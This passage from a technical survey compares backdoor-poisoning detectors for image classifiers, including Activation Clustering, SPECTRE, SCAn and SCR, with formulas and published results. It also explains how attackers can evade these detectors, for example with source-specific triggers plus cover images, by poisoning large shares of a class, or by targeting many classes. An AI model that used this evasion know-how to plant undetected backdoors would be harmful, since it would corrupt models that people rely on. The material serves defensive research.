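K-means chooses the split that most reduces the sum of squared distances, and the size of a group affects that reduction as much as its position does. Suppose a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the clean and poisoned averages are a distance D apart. Separating the two groups lowers the sum, per image in the class, by

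ε(1 − ε)D².

This same term determines whether Spectral Signatures finds the right direction. K-means could instead split the clean images in half along an ordinary direction, such as the angle of the picture. If the images follow a bell curve with standard deviation s in that direction, this split lowers the sum by about 0.64s² per image. K-means tends to produce whichever split lowers the sum more.

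In the toy case from the previous section, D is 6 and s is 1. At 5% poison, separating the poisoned images saves 1.71 and splitting the clean ones saves 0.64, so k-means separates the poison. At 1%, separating the poison saves only 0.36, so k-means splits the class by angle instead, and poisoned images end up in both halves. The switch happens at about 1.8% poison. Independent component analysis usually rescales its components to have equal spread, which would raise that threshold to about 2.5% in this example. The poison is harder to separate when the clean images form two clumps, because splitting the clumps saves more than splitting a bell curve.

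Xiong, Wu and Chen showed in *K-means clustering versus validation measures* (2006) that k-means tends to produce groups of relatively uniform size. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) describes the same "uniform effect" on data whose true groups differ greatly in size.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) clearly showed the effect on backdoor detection in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. They used handwritten digits again, with a 3-by-3 patch and wrong labels, and varied the poisoned share of the target class. For each share, they attacked all ten digits in turn and averaged the results. They applied the relative-size rule, with a limit chosen to produce few false alarms on clean images.

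| Poisoned share of the class | AUROC | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0% |
| 5.0% | 0.628 | 9.9% |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 39.5% |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 79.2% |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 99.4% |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 99.3% |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0% |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 0% |

The true positive rates at the top of the table are close to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. This suggests that the method caught nearly all the poison in one, four and eight of the ten target digit classes, respectively, and none in the others. K-means should produce this pattern if it switches abruptly from one split to another.

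At the 2.5% poisoning rate, the network had learned the trigger, and its features still distinguished poisoned images from clean ones. Guo and colleagues' detector shortens the vectors differently, looks for dense regions of any size, and then uses trusted images to test each region. It found 90.8% of the poisoned images while flagging 5.1% of the clean images in the same class. Activation Clustering therefore seems to have failed at this rate because of its two-way split and size rule.

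The decision rule failed in the last two rows. At 35.9%, the clustering separated clean and poisoned images almost perfectly, but the poisoned group was larger than the limit, so the rule accepted both groups. At 55%, the clean images were in the minority, so any rule that flags the smaller group flags the wrong one.

At 9.6%, the results are much worse than the near-perfect ones Chen and colleagues report at 10%. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues took the poisoned images from all nine other digits, while Chen and colleagues used a single source digit in their main tests. Poison from many sources is more varied and probably harder for k-means to separate as one group. At 13.4%, the AUROC was only 0.610 with clean labels, compared with 0.958 with wrong labels. This gap would be expected if much of the separation comes from the source class.

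Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, found that k-means could split a CIFAR-10 class by natural variation instead of separating out the poison when about 10% of the class was poisoned. They told the method which class was the target and removed the smaller group. In twelve attacks with triggers of a few pixels, a network with wide layers gave good results in eight, where the smaller group contained at most 0.4% of the clean images. With a narrower network, the smaller group contained between 20% and 43% of the clean images in eleven of the twelve attacks, although it usually also contained most of the poison.

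The suggested silhouette threshold didn't carry over either, and such thresholds seem to have little meaning outside the setting where they were calibrated. To avoid false alarms on clean data while catching as many attacks as possible, Xiang and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.52 for the wide network and 0.29 for the narrow one. Even with this tuning, which a real defender could not do without clean data, the method missed most of their 18 attacks on the wide network. *FL-PBM* (2026), a defence for models that many devices train together, accepts a two-way split only if its silhouette score is above 0.9. It uses another clustering method and different features, so its scores are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, whose poisoned image classes never scored above 0.33.

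### Combining clustering with the spectral score

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures use the same feature vectors in different ways. Tamang tested whether each method works where the other fails, using chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. The X-rays come from PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of 4,708 small training images labelled normal or pneumonia. The attack put a 3-by-3 white square on pneumonia images and labelled them normal. Each setting had five training runs.

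Spectral scores from different classes are not comparable, so Tamang converts each one into a percentile rank between 0 and 1 within its class. For the clustering half, Tamang runs k-means on ten components and flags the smaller group only if it holds at most 35% of the class. Without this limit, every clean class would have a flagged group. The fused score is the average of the percentile rank and the flag, which is 1 for images in a flagged group and 0 for all others.

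| Data and poisoning rate (whole dataset) | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Clustering true positive rate | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

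The first row shows that clustering can find even a small group of poisoned images. They were only 4% of the normal X-rays, yet clustering found nearly all of them. Presumably the trigger changed their activations much more than the ordinary differences between small, similar-looking X-rays do.

The fused score is better than the spectral score alone in every row but the last, but clustering has nearly all the influence on it. A flagged image scores at least 0.5 and an unflagged one at most 0.5, so the spectral rank only decides the order within each group. On the X-rays at 10%, clustering flagged no clean images, so its yes-or-no flag alone has an AUROC of about 0.998. Adding the spectral rank did not improve on that.

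Tamang also tried a stricter rule, which flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is at least 0.9. This rule can't raise recall (the true positive rate) above that of either test alone, because every image it flags has passed both tests. It can only improve precision, and in the one X-ray run that Tamang reports in detail, at 5% poison, clustering alone already had 100% precision and 100% recall. Requiring both tests kept precision at 100% but cut recall to 61.7%.

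The 0.9 cut-off explains that number exactly. The target class had 1,449 images in this run, of which 235 were poisoned. Only the top tenth of the class, about 145 images, can have a rank of 0.9 or more. All 145 were poisoned, so the rule caught as many as it could but missed the other 90. The largest share of poisoned images it can catch falls as the attacker adds more of them. At 10% poison, that share would be about 36% on the X-rays, however good the spectral ranking was.

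*SCRUB-FL* (2026), another defence for jointly trained models, instead selects every image that either method flags. Its recall is therefore at least as high as the better detector's, but it also includes the false alarms of both.

On CIFAR-10, clustering falsely flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images in two of the five runs with no poisoned data, and the agreement rule still flagged some images in both. Tamang doesn't explain this, but each count would fit a single class of 5,000 images whose smaller group fell just inside the guard, at 34.6% and 30.0% of the class. Chen and colleagues also saw clean classes split 70/30.

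The guard may also explain the last row of the table. With half the target class poisoned, a correct split would give two groups of about equal size, and both would pass the guard. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, so the fused score depended entirely on a spectral ranking that was close to random. If the split follows the poison, an attacker needs to poison only about 5.4% of CIFAR-10 to push the poisoned group past 35% of its class. Raising the guard to 50% would not help, because the smaller group in every clean class would then count as poisoned.

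## SPECTRE and SCAn: estimating normal variation first

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for whatever divides a class most strongly. Neither measures how much clean images of that class normally differ, so ordinary variation can hide the poisoned images or be mistaken for them. SPECTRE and SCAn estimate the normal variation first, then look for images that don't fit it.

### The earlier detectors on other images

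In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) re-tested the two earlier detectors on ImageNet photographs and on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. For ImageNet, they used 20 classes of 800 images, the AlexNet network and a 30-by-30 patch in varying positions. They randomly chose ten pairs of source and target classes and added 400 poisoned images to the target class for each pair. For GTSRB, they chose three pairs, added 800 poisoned images for each, and put an 8-by-8 patch in the bottom-right corner of the 32-by-32 images.

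Spectral Signatures removed at most 174 of the 400 poisoned images (44%) on ImageNet and at most 215 of the 800 (27%) on GTSRB. The retrained networks still gave the attacker's answer on 55% to 97% of triggered images.

The removal figures make the method look somewhat worse than it is. Wang and colleagues deleted the top-scoring 15% of images, which suits a class with 10% poison, but a third of each ImageNet target class was poisoned. If the 15% applied to a class of 1,200 images, the method could delete only 180, so even a perfect ranking would have removed 45% of the poison. In the best run, 174 of the 180 deleted images were poisoned. Other runs do show a real weakness. The method removed 56 poisoned images in one run and none in another, while deleting 180 images at random would remove about 60.

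Wang and colleagues tried several thresholds for Activation Clustering's silhouette score, which measures how cleanly a class splits in two. These are the results for the ordinary BadNets attack.

| Silhouette threshold | ImageNet: poisoned classes flagged | ImageNet: clean classes flagged | GTSRB: poisoned classes flagged | GTSRB: clean classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51.0% | 38.4% | 100% | 59.5% |
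| 0.12 | 8.0% | 19.5% | 66.7% | 32.4% |
| 0.15 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 18.8% |

No threshold in the recommended range separates clean classes from poisoned ones, because both scored between about 0.08 and 0.14. The grouping worked better than the threshold. When Wang and colleagues assumed that the method had already found the poisoned class, that class's smaller group held 80% of the poisoned ImageNet images and 7% of the clean ones.

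### Whitening in two dimensions

Whitening rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. Suppose the clean images in a class have a standard deviation of 10 along an ordinary direction, such as the brightness of the background, and 1 along the direction in which the trigger shifts an image. The trigger shifts an image by 6, and 2% of the images in the class contain it.

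| Variance of the whole class | Ordinary direction | Trigger direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 100 | 1.71 |
| Divided by the clean standard deviations | 1 | 1.71 |
| Divided by the standard deviations of the whole class | 1 | 1 |

In the original features, Spectral Signatures would pick the ordinary direction because its variance is much larger. Dividing each coordinate by its clean standard deviation shrinks the features tenfold along that direction and leaves them unchanged along the trigger direction, which now has the larger variance.

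Whitening has just as large an effect on single images. For example, a clean image might lie 12 units from the clean average along the ordinary direction and 0.5 along the trigger direction, while a poisoned image lies 3 units away along the ordinary direction and 6 along the trigger direction. Before whitening, the clean image is farther from the average, at a distance of 12.0 compared with 6.7 for the poisoned image. After whitening, the clean image is at 1.3 and the poisoned image is at 6.0.

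The last row of the table shows why the defender needs the variation of the clean images alone. If the defender measures variation on the whole class, the poisoned images inflate the estimate in the direction that would distinguish them. Whitening with that estimate gives every direction a variance of 1, which erases the signature.

Real feature directions also vary together, so the defender needs more than their standard deviations. The defender multiplies the centred feature vectors by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance along each direction and how the directions are correlated.

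### How SPECTRE scores an image

The defender has to estimate how clean images vary without knowing which images are clean. Hayase and colleagues do this with robust statistics, which estimates averages and variances from data that someone may have partly corrupted. Their method, SPECTRE, takes as input the feature vectors of one class and an assumed ratio ε of poisoned to clean images in that class.

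1. Centre the vectors and keep only their coordinates along the k directions of greatest variation.
2. Estimate the average and covariance of the clean images robustly.
3. Whiten all the images with these estimates.
4. Score each image and remove the highest-scoring ones, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned images.
5. Train a new network on the rest.

The second step assumes that the clean images follow a bell curve in every direction. The algorithm starts with the ordinary covariance of the whole class, which determines how many images a bell curve would place at each distance from the centre. It finds the quadratic function of the features whose spread most exceeds that prediction and drops the images in the tail that holds more than the bell curve predicts. Then it recomputes the covariance and repeats until no large excess remains. A similar filter estimates the average.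 The scoring step includes the dropped images again, so a clean image dropped by mistake can still stay in the dataset.

This estimator is guaranteed to be accurate only with on the order of d²/ε² images, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 features and 5% poison, that would be 6.7 billion images, and a CIFAR-10 class has about 5,000. The first step therefore reduces the number of dimensions to k. Even with k = 20, the formula gives 160,000 images, up to a constant and logarithmic factors, so the support for SPECTRE on real data is mainly experimental. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, a later paper on networks that many devices train together, proves in a simplified setting that a defence with SPECTRE as its filter prevents the network from learning a backdoor.

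After whitening, the defender could score images by their squared distance from the centre, or by their squared projection onto the single direction of greatest variance. SPECTRE's score, called the quantum entropy or QUE score, lies between the two. For a whitened vector h, it is

hᵀQh / trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)).

Here S is the covariance of all the whitened images, I is the identity matrix (the covariance the clean images should now have), and ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The score is a weighted average of the image's squared coordinates. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout, which gives the direction of greatest variance a weight of e⁴, or about 55, compared with 1 for a direction that varies only as much as clean images do. When α is zero, the score is the squared distance divided by k. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the single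 projection.

The compromise helps because poison can occupy one direction or several. Hayase and colleagues counted the poisoned images that each score left behind.

| Attack | Squared distance | QUE score, α = 4 | Single projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 images | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 images | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 images | 22 | 5 | 5 |

### Choosing the number of dimensions

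If k, the number of directions kept, is too small, the direction that separates poisoned images from clean ones may be left out. If k is too large, the directions kept include some where clean images don't follow a bell curve, which makes the covariance estimate inaccurate. No single value works for every attack. A clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images required k to be at most 55, while a two-pixel attack with 31 poisoned images required at least 85.

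SPECTRE tries a range of values for k. For each one, it removes the images it suspects, measures the covariance of the rest, whitens the whole class with that covariance and computes the average QUE score. If it has removed the poisoned images, the covariance reflects only clean images, so the poisoned ones stand out strongly when the whole class is whitened. SPECTRE keeps the k with the highest average score.

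Across the attacks that Hayase and colleagues tried, this rule removed 98.2% of the poisoned images on average and 87.1% in the worst case. Choosing the best possible k for each attack would have removed 98.6% on average and 90.3% in the worst case. A fixed k of 20 removed 76.5% on average but none in the worst case.

SPECTRE also computes this average score for every class and picks the class with the highest value as the target, which was correct in every attack with a success rate above 33%. Unlike Spectral Signatures, it therefore deletes no images from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. But because SPECTRE always picks exactly one class, it would also pick one in a clean dataset, and it would miss one if an attacker had chosen two.

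### Tests with triggers of a few pixels

The main tests used the CIFAR-10 attacks that defeated Spectral Signatures, whose triggers were one to three pixels. Hayase and colleagues also ran a version of Activation Clustering, specifying which of its two groups held more poison. Each method removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned.

| Trigger and poisoned images | Attack success rate, no cleaning | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success rate after SPECTRE |
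|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 94.2% | 375 | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel, 250 | 89.0% | 54 | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel, 125 | 62.7% | 11 | 122 | 0.0% |
| One pixel, 62 | 33.1% | 2 | 59 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, 500 | 99.0% | 204 | 486 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, 125 | 61.6% | 4 | 122 | 0.0% |

In the one-pixel attack, SPECTRE still removed 30 of 31 poisoned images. It found none when there were only 15, but the attack no longer worked with so few. In the clean-label attacks, it removed every poisoned image whenever there were at least 62, while Spectral Signatures had found none at 62. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 91% and 93.5% throughout.

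The pixel results in the table are for trucks labelled as deer. With SPECTRE, the one-pixel attack's success rate after retraining was at most 7.5% on the nine other pairs of classes. The highest rates were for dogs and cats, which a network without a backdoor also tends to confuse.

The three-pixel attack was harder to detect. With 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed at most one for three of the nine pairs. For dogs and cats, the attack success rate after cleaning was 66.8%, higher than the 53.3% without any cleaning. With 500 poisoned images for planes and trucks, SPECTRE removed 374, and the remaining 126 still gave a success rate of 57.6%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges the clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer, so their feature vectors are already alike at the layer SPECTRE examines. If so, a better covariance estimate wouldn't help, since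 whitening can only enlarge a difference that the features contain.

SPECTRE's results also vary by dataset. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against an attack on dataset distillation, which condenses a training set into a few synthetic images. Given the target class, SPECTRE separated clean from poisoned images on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on STL10 never exceeded 50%. The attack differs greatly from placing a fixed patch on a photograph, so these results are weak evidence about how well SPECTRE detects small patches.

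### Triggers that work on one class only

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SCAn to address a different problem. Most backdoor triggers are source-agnostic, meaning they work on images of any class, even if the attacker never intended it. In one test on GTSRB, Tang and colleagues added a small box to 200 images of a single sign class and gave them the target label. The resulting network gave the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class, but also to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. It had learned to treat the box as sufficient for the label, since it also gave the target label to 98.7% of random pictures that belonged to no class but had the box added.

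A source-specific trigger works only on images of one chosen class, the source class. To create one, the attacker adds two kinds of image. Attack images show the source class with the trigger and have the target label. Cover images show other classes with the same trigger and keep their correct labels. For example, stop signs with a sticker would be labeled "speed limit", while warning signs with the same sticker would still be labeled "warning". The sticker alone no longer predicts the label, so the network has to learn to respond to the combination of a sticker and a stop sign.

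The attack needs few cover images. When attack images made up 2% of the training set and cover images 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. With cover images at 1%, those rates were 98.0% and 4.7%.

Detectors that rely on a strong trigger have trouble with source-specific triggers. With a source-agnostic trigger, the network's response to the patch largely determines the feature vector, so the poisoned images form a separate group. With a source-specific trigger, the vector also depends on the ordinary features the network uses to recognise the object. When Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along its two main directions, the clean and poisoned images were separate for the source-agnostic trigger and mixed together for the source-specific one.

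When its threshold was set to catch 95% of poisoned classes, Activation Clustering flagged no clean classes against ordinary triggers. Against source-specific triggers, it flagged 77.5% of the clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10.

However, poisoned and clean images that mix in a two-dimensional plot may still separate in another direction, and the re-tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that the blurring varies by dataset. When given the poisoned class, Activation Clustering found 74.9% of the poisoned images with a source-specific trigger on ImageNet, compared with 80.3% with an ordinary trigger. On GTSRB, it found 82.9% with a source-specific trigger and 71.4% with an ordinary one.

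### SCAn: one group or two

SCAn, short for Statistical Contamination Analyzer, uses information from the other classes to judge each class. It treats a feature vector r as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + e.

The first part, μ, is the identity of the class, and every clean image in the class shares it. The second, e, is the variation of the individual image, such as the pose and lighting in a photograph of a face. Tang and colleagues assume that e follows a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ in every class. Different people smile in much the same way, so the defender can learn from one set of faces how a smile changes the features, and apply that to another set.

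A clean class then has one identity, while a poisoned target class has two, one for the genuine images and one for the poisoned ones. The algorithm tests whether one identity or two fits each class better.

1. Estimate Σ from a set of clean reference images, along with how the identities of the classes vary.
2. For each class in the suspect dataset, estimate a single identity μ.
3. Split the class into two groups at random and estimate an identity for each, μ₁ and μ₂.
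4. Reassign every image to the nearer identity, measuring distance after whitening with Σ, and re-estimate both identities. Repeat until the groups stop changing.
5. Compute how much better two identities fit than one.

The measure in the last step is a likelihood ratio, which for this model reduces to

J = Σ over images [(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μⱼ)],

where the first Σ denotes a sum, Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and μⱼ is the identity of the image's own group. J is the amount by which the split reduces the squared distances, in whitened units.

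Steps 3 and 4 are nearly the same as running k-means on whitened features. J is therefore positive even for a clean class. SCAn needs a way to tell an ordinary reduction from a suspicious one, and it compares the classes with one another:

J* = |J − median J| / (1.4826 × median distance of the J values from their median).

SCAn classifies a class as poisoned if its J* exceeds e², or about 7.39. Suppose five classes have J values of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 60. The median is 12, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 48, and the median of those distances is 1. The last class has a J* of about 32, and the others are all below 1.4. Using medians keeps one extreme class from distorting the standard it is compared against.

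### How well SCAn works

To compare SCAn with Activation Clustering, Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks with source-specific backdoors on GTSRB, covering all 43 target classes and 32 variations of trigger and position. At a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned classes, SCAn flagged 0.15% of the clean ones. It flagged no clean classes in 320 such networks on CIFAR-10. It also worked on large object and face datasets. SCAn still detected the poisoned class with the most difficult trigger they tried, a 2-by-2 box in the centre of the image, which brought the two groups closest together.

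All these attacks used a lot of poison. The GTSRB networks were trained with 800 attack images in the target class, where an average class has only about 900 genuine images. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 attack images made up a sixth of the enlarged class. SCAn's split works like k-means, so it should also have difficulty with small groups.

Wang and colleagues re-tested SCAn and broadly confirmed that it can find poisoned classes. Against BadNets, it found every poisoned class on ImageNet and GTSRB, and flagged 4.2% and 5.2% of clean classes, respectively. Its suspect groups were much less useful for deciding which images to delete. On ImageNet, the suspect group contained 65.8% of the poisoned images and 32.6% of the clean ones. On GTSRB, it contained 35.0% of the poisoned images and 52.1% of the clean ones, so deleting it would have raised the poisoned share of the class.

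It is odd that SCAn could recognise every poisoned class from such a poor split. The poison may have made the class vary more in several directions, which would raise J even if the best split didn't separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. The re-implementation may also differ from the original, and Wang and colleagues were comparing SCAn with their own detector.

That detector, PiDAn, also estimates normal variation first, but more crudely. It discards the main directions of variation in a class, enough to cover 95% of the variance. It then looks for a pattern that many images share in what remains, and weights each image by how strongly it shows that pattern. Against BadNets, the suspect group contained 96.5% of the poisoned ImageNet images and 3.0% of the clean ones. But when there were only 5% as many poisoned images as genuine ones, PiDAn's class score fell below its usual threshold,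 even though the attacks still succeeded 65% of the time on ImageNet and 80% on GTSRB.

### What each method has to assume

| | SPECTRE | SCAn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of poisoned images | The defender supplies a limit | No limit needed |
| Clean reference images | None | A small set |
| Variation of clean images | Bell curve within the target class | Bell curve with the same covariance in every class |
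| Poisoned classes | One | Fewer than half |

SPECTRE's limit controls both the robust estimate and the number of deletions. If the limit is too low, poisoned images remain however good the ranking is, as happened with Spectral Signatures on ImageNet.

SCAn's clean set can be very small when there is only one target class. On GTSRB, Tang and colleagues needed only 0.3% of the dataset, or about 120 images across all 43 classes. Detection still worked when 17% of the images in each class of that set were contaminated.

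An attacker can increase the amount of clean data SCAn needs by targeting more classes. With a clean set of 1% of the data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes once there were eight triggers with different targets. Detecting 21 poisoned classes out of 43 required a clean set of 18%. If more than half the classes are poisoned, the median reflects poisoned classes and the outlier rule fails. Such an attack is harder to hide, however, and less effective. On the large object collection, targeting more than half the classes cut accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

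The shared covariance is probably the weakest of these assumptions. In the face dataset, the classes for people with both baby and adult photographs had higher J* values than other clean classes because their images formed two groups. Their values were still well below those of the poisoned classes, but a more varied class in another dataset might not be.

The outlier rule also needs enough classes to compare. With only two classes, such as the normal and pneumonia X-rays that Tamang used, the median lies midway between the two J values, and both are equally far from it. J* is then always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, so SCAn cannot flag either class, however many poisoned images it contains.

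## SCR and the 2026 comparisons of detectors

SPECTRE and SCAn describe the normal variation of a class with one average and one covariance matrix, and compare every image in the class with that description. SCR (Semantic Counterfactual Residualization), by Yang and colleagues, instead builds a separate reference for each image by mixing trusted images of the same class to match it as closely as possible. It then subtracts the reference and looks for a pattern in what remains.

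### Subtracting what clean images can explain

The defender trains a network on the suspect data and runs both the suspect images and the clean reference images through it. Let h be the feature vector of a suspect image, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the feature vectors of the clean reference images with the same label. SCR chooses weights α₁, α₂ and so on that minimise

‖h − Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖².

No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The second term favours spreading the weight over several references. The residual is the part of the image that the best mix doesn't reproduce:

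r = h − Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ.

The limits on the weights keep the mix within the range of the clean references. With unlimited positive and negative weights, SCR could magnify small differences between clean images until they resembled the trigger, which would then vanish from the residual.

Suppose the features have two directions. The first is background brightness, and the trigger shifts an image by 6 along the second. The class has two clean references, at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and λ is zero.

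| Image | Feature vector | Best clean mix | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (7, 0) | (7, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Clean, very bright | (17, 0) | (10, 0) | (7, 0) |
| Poisoned, dark | (2, 6) | (2, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Poisoned, bright | (7, 6) | (7, 0) | (0, 6) |

The two poisoned images differ in brightness but have the same residual, because the mix accounts for their brightness. The very bright clean image has the longest residual because no reference is as bright. A long residual is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, so SCR searches for a residual that many images in the class share.

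### From residuals to flagged images

For each class, SCR assumes that the residuals come from two bell-shaped groups, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift u:

p(r) = (1 − π) N(0, I) + π N(u, I).

Here π is the share of images in the shifted group, and I is the identity matrix, which gives both groups the same spread in every direction. SCR estimates π and u by repeatedly calculating how likely each image is to belong to the shifted group, then using those probabilities to recalculate the shift.

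Clean classes also produce some shift, so SCR compares the classes. It measures the strength of each shift as U = ‖u‖/√d, where d is the length of the feature vector, and computes

Z = (U − median U) / (median distance of the U values from their median).

Only classes with Z above 10 go on to the next step. This screening resembles SCAn's outlier rule, and neither can flag anything in a dataset with only two classes, such as Tamang's chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues designed the screening for attacks with a single target class and leave attacks with several targets to future work.

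Within a class that passes, each image's score is the component of its residual r along the shared shift u, s = (u/‖u‖) · r. In the toy example, both poisoned images score 6 and the very bright clean image scores 0.

The clean references supply the cut-off. SCR rebuilds each reference from the others in its class, scores the result, and sets the cut-off at

average score + t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/m),

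where m is the number of references and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. With 30 references and a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the cut-off is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The defender does not have to guess how many images the attacker poisoned.

### What each step contributes

Yang and colleagues replaced one part of SCR at a time and averaged the results over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

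| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |
| Subtract the average reference | 90.51% / 0.58% | 77.48% / 0.01% | 44.44% / 0.04% |
| Subtract the nearest reference | 18.13% / 0.16% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Subtract the average of the five nearest | 80.08% / 0.37% | 88.36% / 0.01% | 65.56% / 0.04% |
| No class screening | 99.81% / 47.07% | 99.87% / 56.22% | 99.81% / 63.03% |
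| Score by residual length | 70.23% / 0.72% | 15.97% / 0.02% | 25.48% / 0.03% |

Without class screening, SCR flags about half of all clean images. In a clean class, the estimated shift follows an accidental pattern in the suspect images. Those images then score high along the shift, but the reference images do not, because they were not used to choose its direction.

The individual mixes seem to matter mainly because they help the poisoned class stand out. The version that subtracts the nearest reference flagged no images, clean or poisoned, on two datasets, which suggests that no class passed the screening. The version that subtracts the average reference caught 44.44% of the poisoned images on Tiny ImageNet, which is what a method would score if it caught all of them in four of the nine attacks and none in the other five. But these versions kept the cut-off of 10, and a different one might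 have suited them better.

### BadNets on CIFAR-10

The main comparison is between SCR and eight other detectors. Two of these, SPECTRE and SCAn, are explained in the previous section. The other six work as follows.

- **Confusion Training** trains a network on the suspect data together with clean images that carry random labels, which disrupts the learning of ordinary images but not of the trigger, so images that the network still fits are suspect.
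- **Beatrix** measures how the activations within an image vary together and compares the result with clean images of the same class.
- **SAM-Beatrix** applies Beatrix to a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that strengthens the network's response to the trigger.
- **AGPD** uses gradients, which show how the network's output would change if its activations changed, and looks for classes and images where they form an unusual pattern.
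- **FLARE** pools abnormal activations from all layers, splits the dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one.
- **PSBD** switches off random parts of the network and measures how far each prediction shifts.

All the methods inspected the same poisoned data and the same kind of network, a ResNet-18. The methods that use clean references had 30 per class. SPECTRE had an advantage because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the exact number of poisoned images. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

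BadNets, the patch attack of Gu and colleagues, is the simplest of the twelve attacks. At a 1% poisoning rate, the CIFAR-10 training set contains 500 poisoned and 49,500 clean images. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 100% | 11.31% | about 5,600 | 8% |
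| SCR | 98.2% | 1.02% | about 505 | 49% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 96.6% | 5.01% | about 2,480 | 16% |
| Confusion Training | 95.2% | 4.00% | about 1,980 | 19% |
| SPECTRE | 94.8% | 0.05% | about 25 | 95% |
| AGPD | 70.8% | 0.00% | at most 2 | over 99% |
| Beatrix | 62.4% | 3.92% | about 1,940 | 14% |
| FLARE | 7.0% | 0.20% | about 100 | 26% |
| SCAn | misses the poisoned class | – | – | – |

SCR catches 491 of the 500 poisoned images and flags about 505 clean ones, so its precision is 49%. PSBD catches all 500 but flags about 6,100 images in total. A defender who checks every flagged image would therefore look at about eleven clean images for each poisoned one with PSBD, and about one with SCR.

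SPECTRE's precision is high partly because it was evidently given the number of poisoned images. It flagged about 499 images in all, which indicates that Yang and colleagues had it remove as many images as they had poisoned, whereas Hayase and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many. A defender without the true count would not know how many images to remove.

The top five detectors differ by at most 26 poisoned images, and whether so few could still implant the backdoor depends on the trigger. AGPD and Beatrix are more worrying because they leave 146 and 188 poisoned images in the dataset.

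### Where the false alarms fall

SCR flags images only in classes that pass the screening, so a false positive rate of 1% across the whole dataset can mean a much higher rate within those classes. If only the target class passed in the BadNets test, SCR flagged about 505 of that class's 5,000 genuine images, or 10%, even though the cut-off is meant to give a rate of 1%.

Yang and colleagues closely examine one clean-label attack, whose trigger is a change in the picture's content, and confirm that only the target class passed. SCR's false positive rate for that attack was 2.44%, or about 1,200 clean images. These would all have come from the target class, which had only 4,500 clean images, so SCR would have discarded more than a quarter of them. The cause is probably that SCR chooses the direction to suit the suspect images, which raises their scores relative to the references. Class screening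 is necessary for the same reason.

SCR flagged no class in any of the three datasets when they were unpoisoned. In this respect it is safer than Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, which delete images even from unpoisoned data.

Retraining shows how much the lost images matter. The results below are averages over all the attacks on each dataset, and "perfect removal" means deleting every poisoned image and no clean ones.

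| Dataset and cleaning | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SCR | 94.61% | 0.54% | 92.95% |
| CIFAR-10, perfect removal | 94.87% | 1.11% | 95.26% |
| CIFAR-100, SCR | 74.75% | 0.08% | 86.33% |
| CIFAR-100, perfect removal | 74.62% | 0.20% | 89.89% |
| Tiny ImageNet, SCR | 63.11% | 0.12% | 85.78% |
| Tiny ImageNet, perfect removal | 62.98% | 1.12% | 88.22% |

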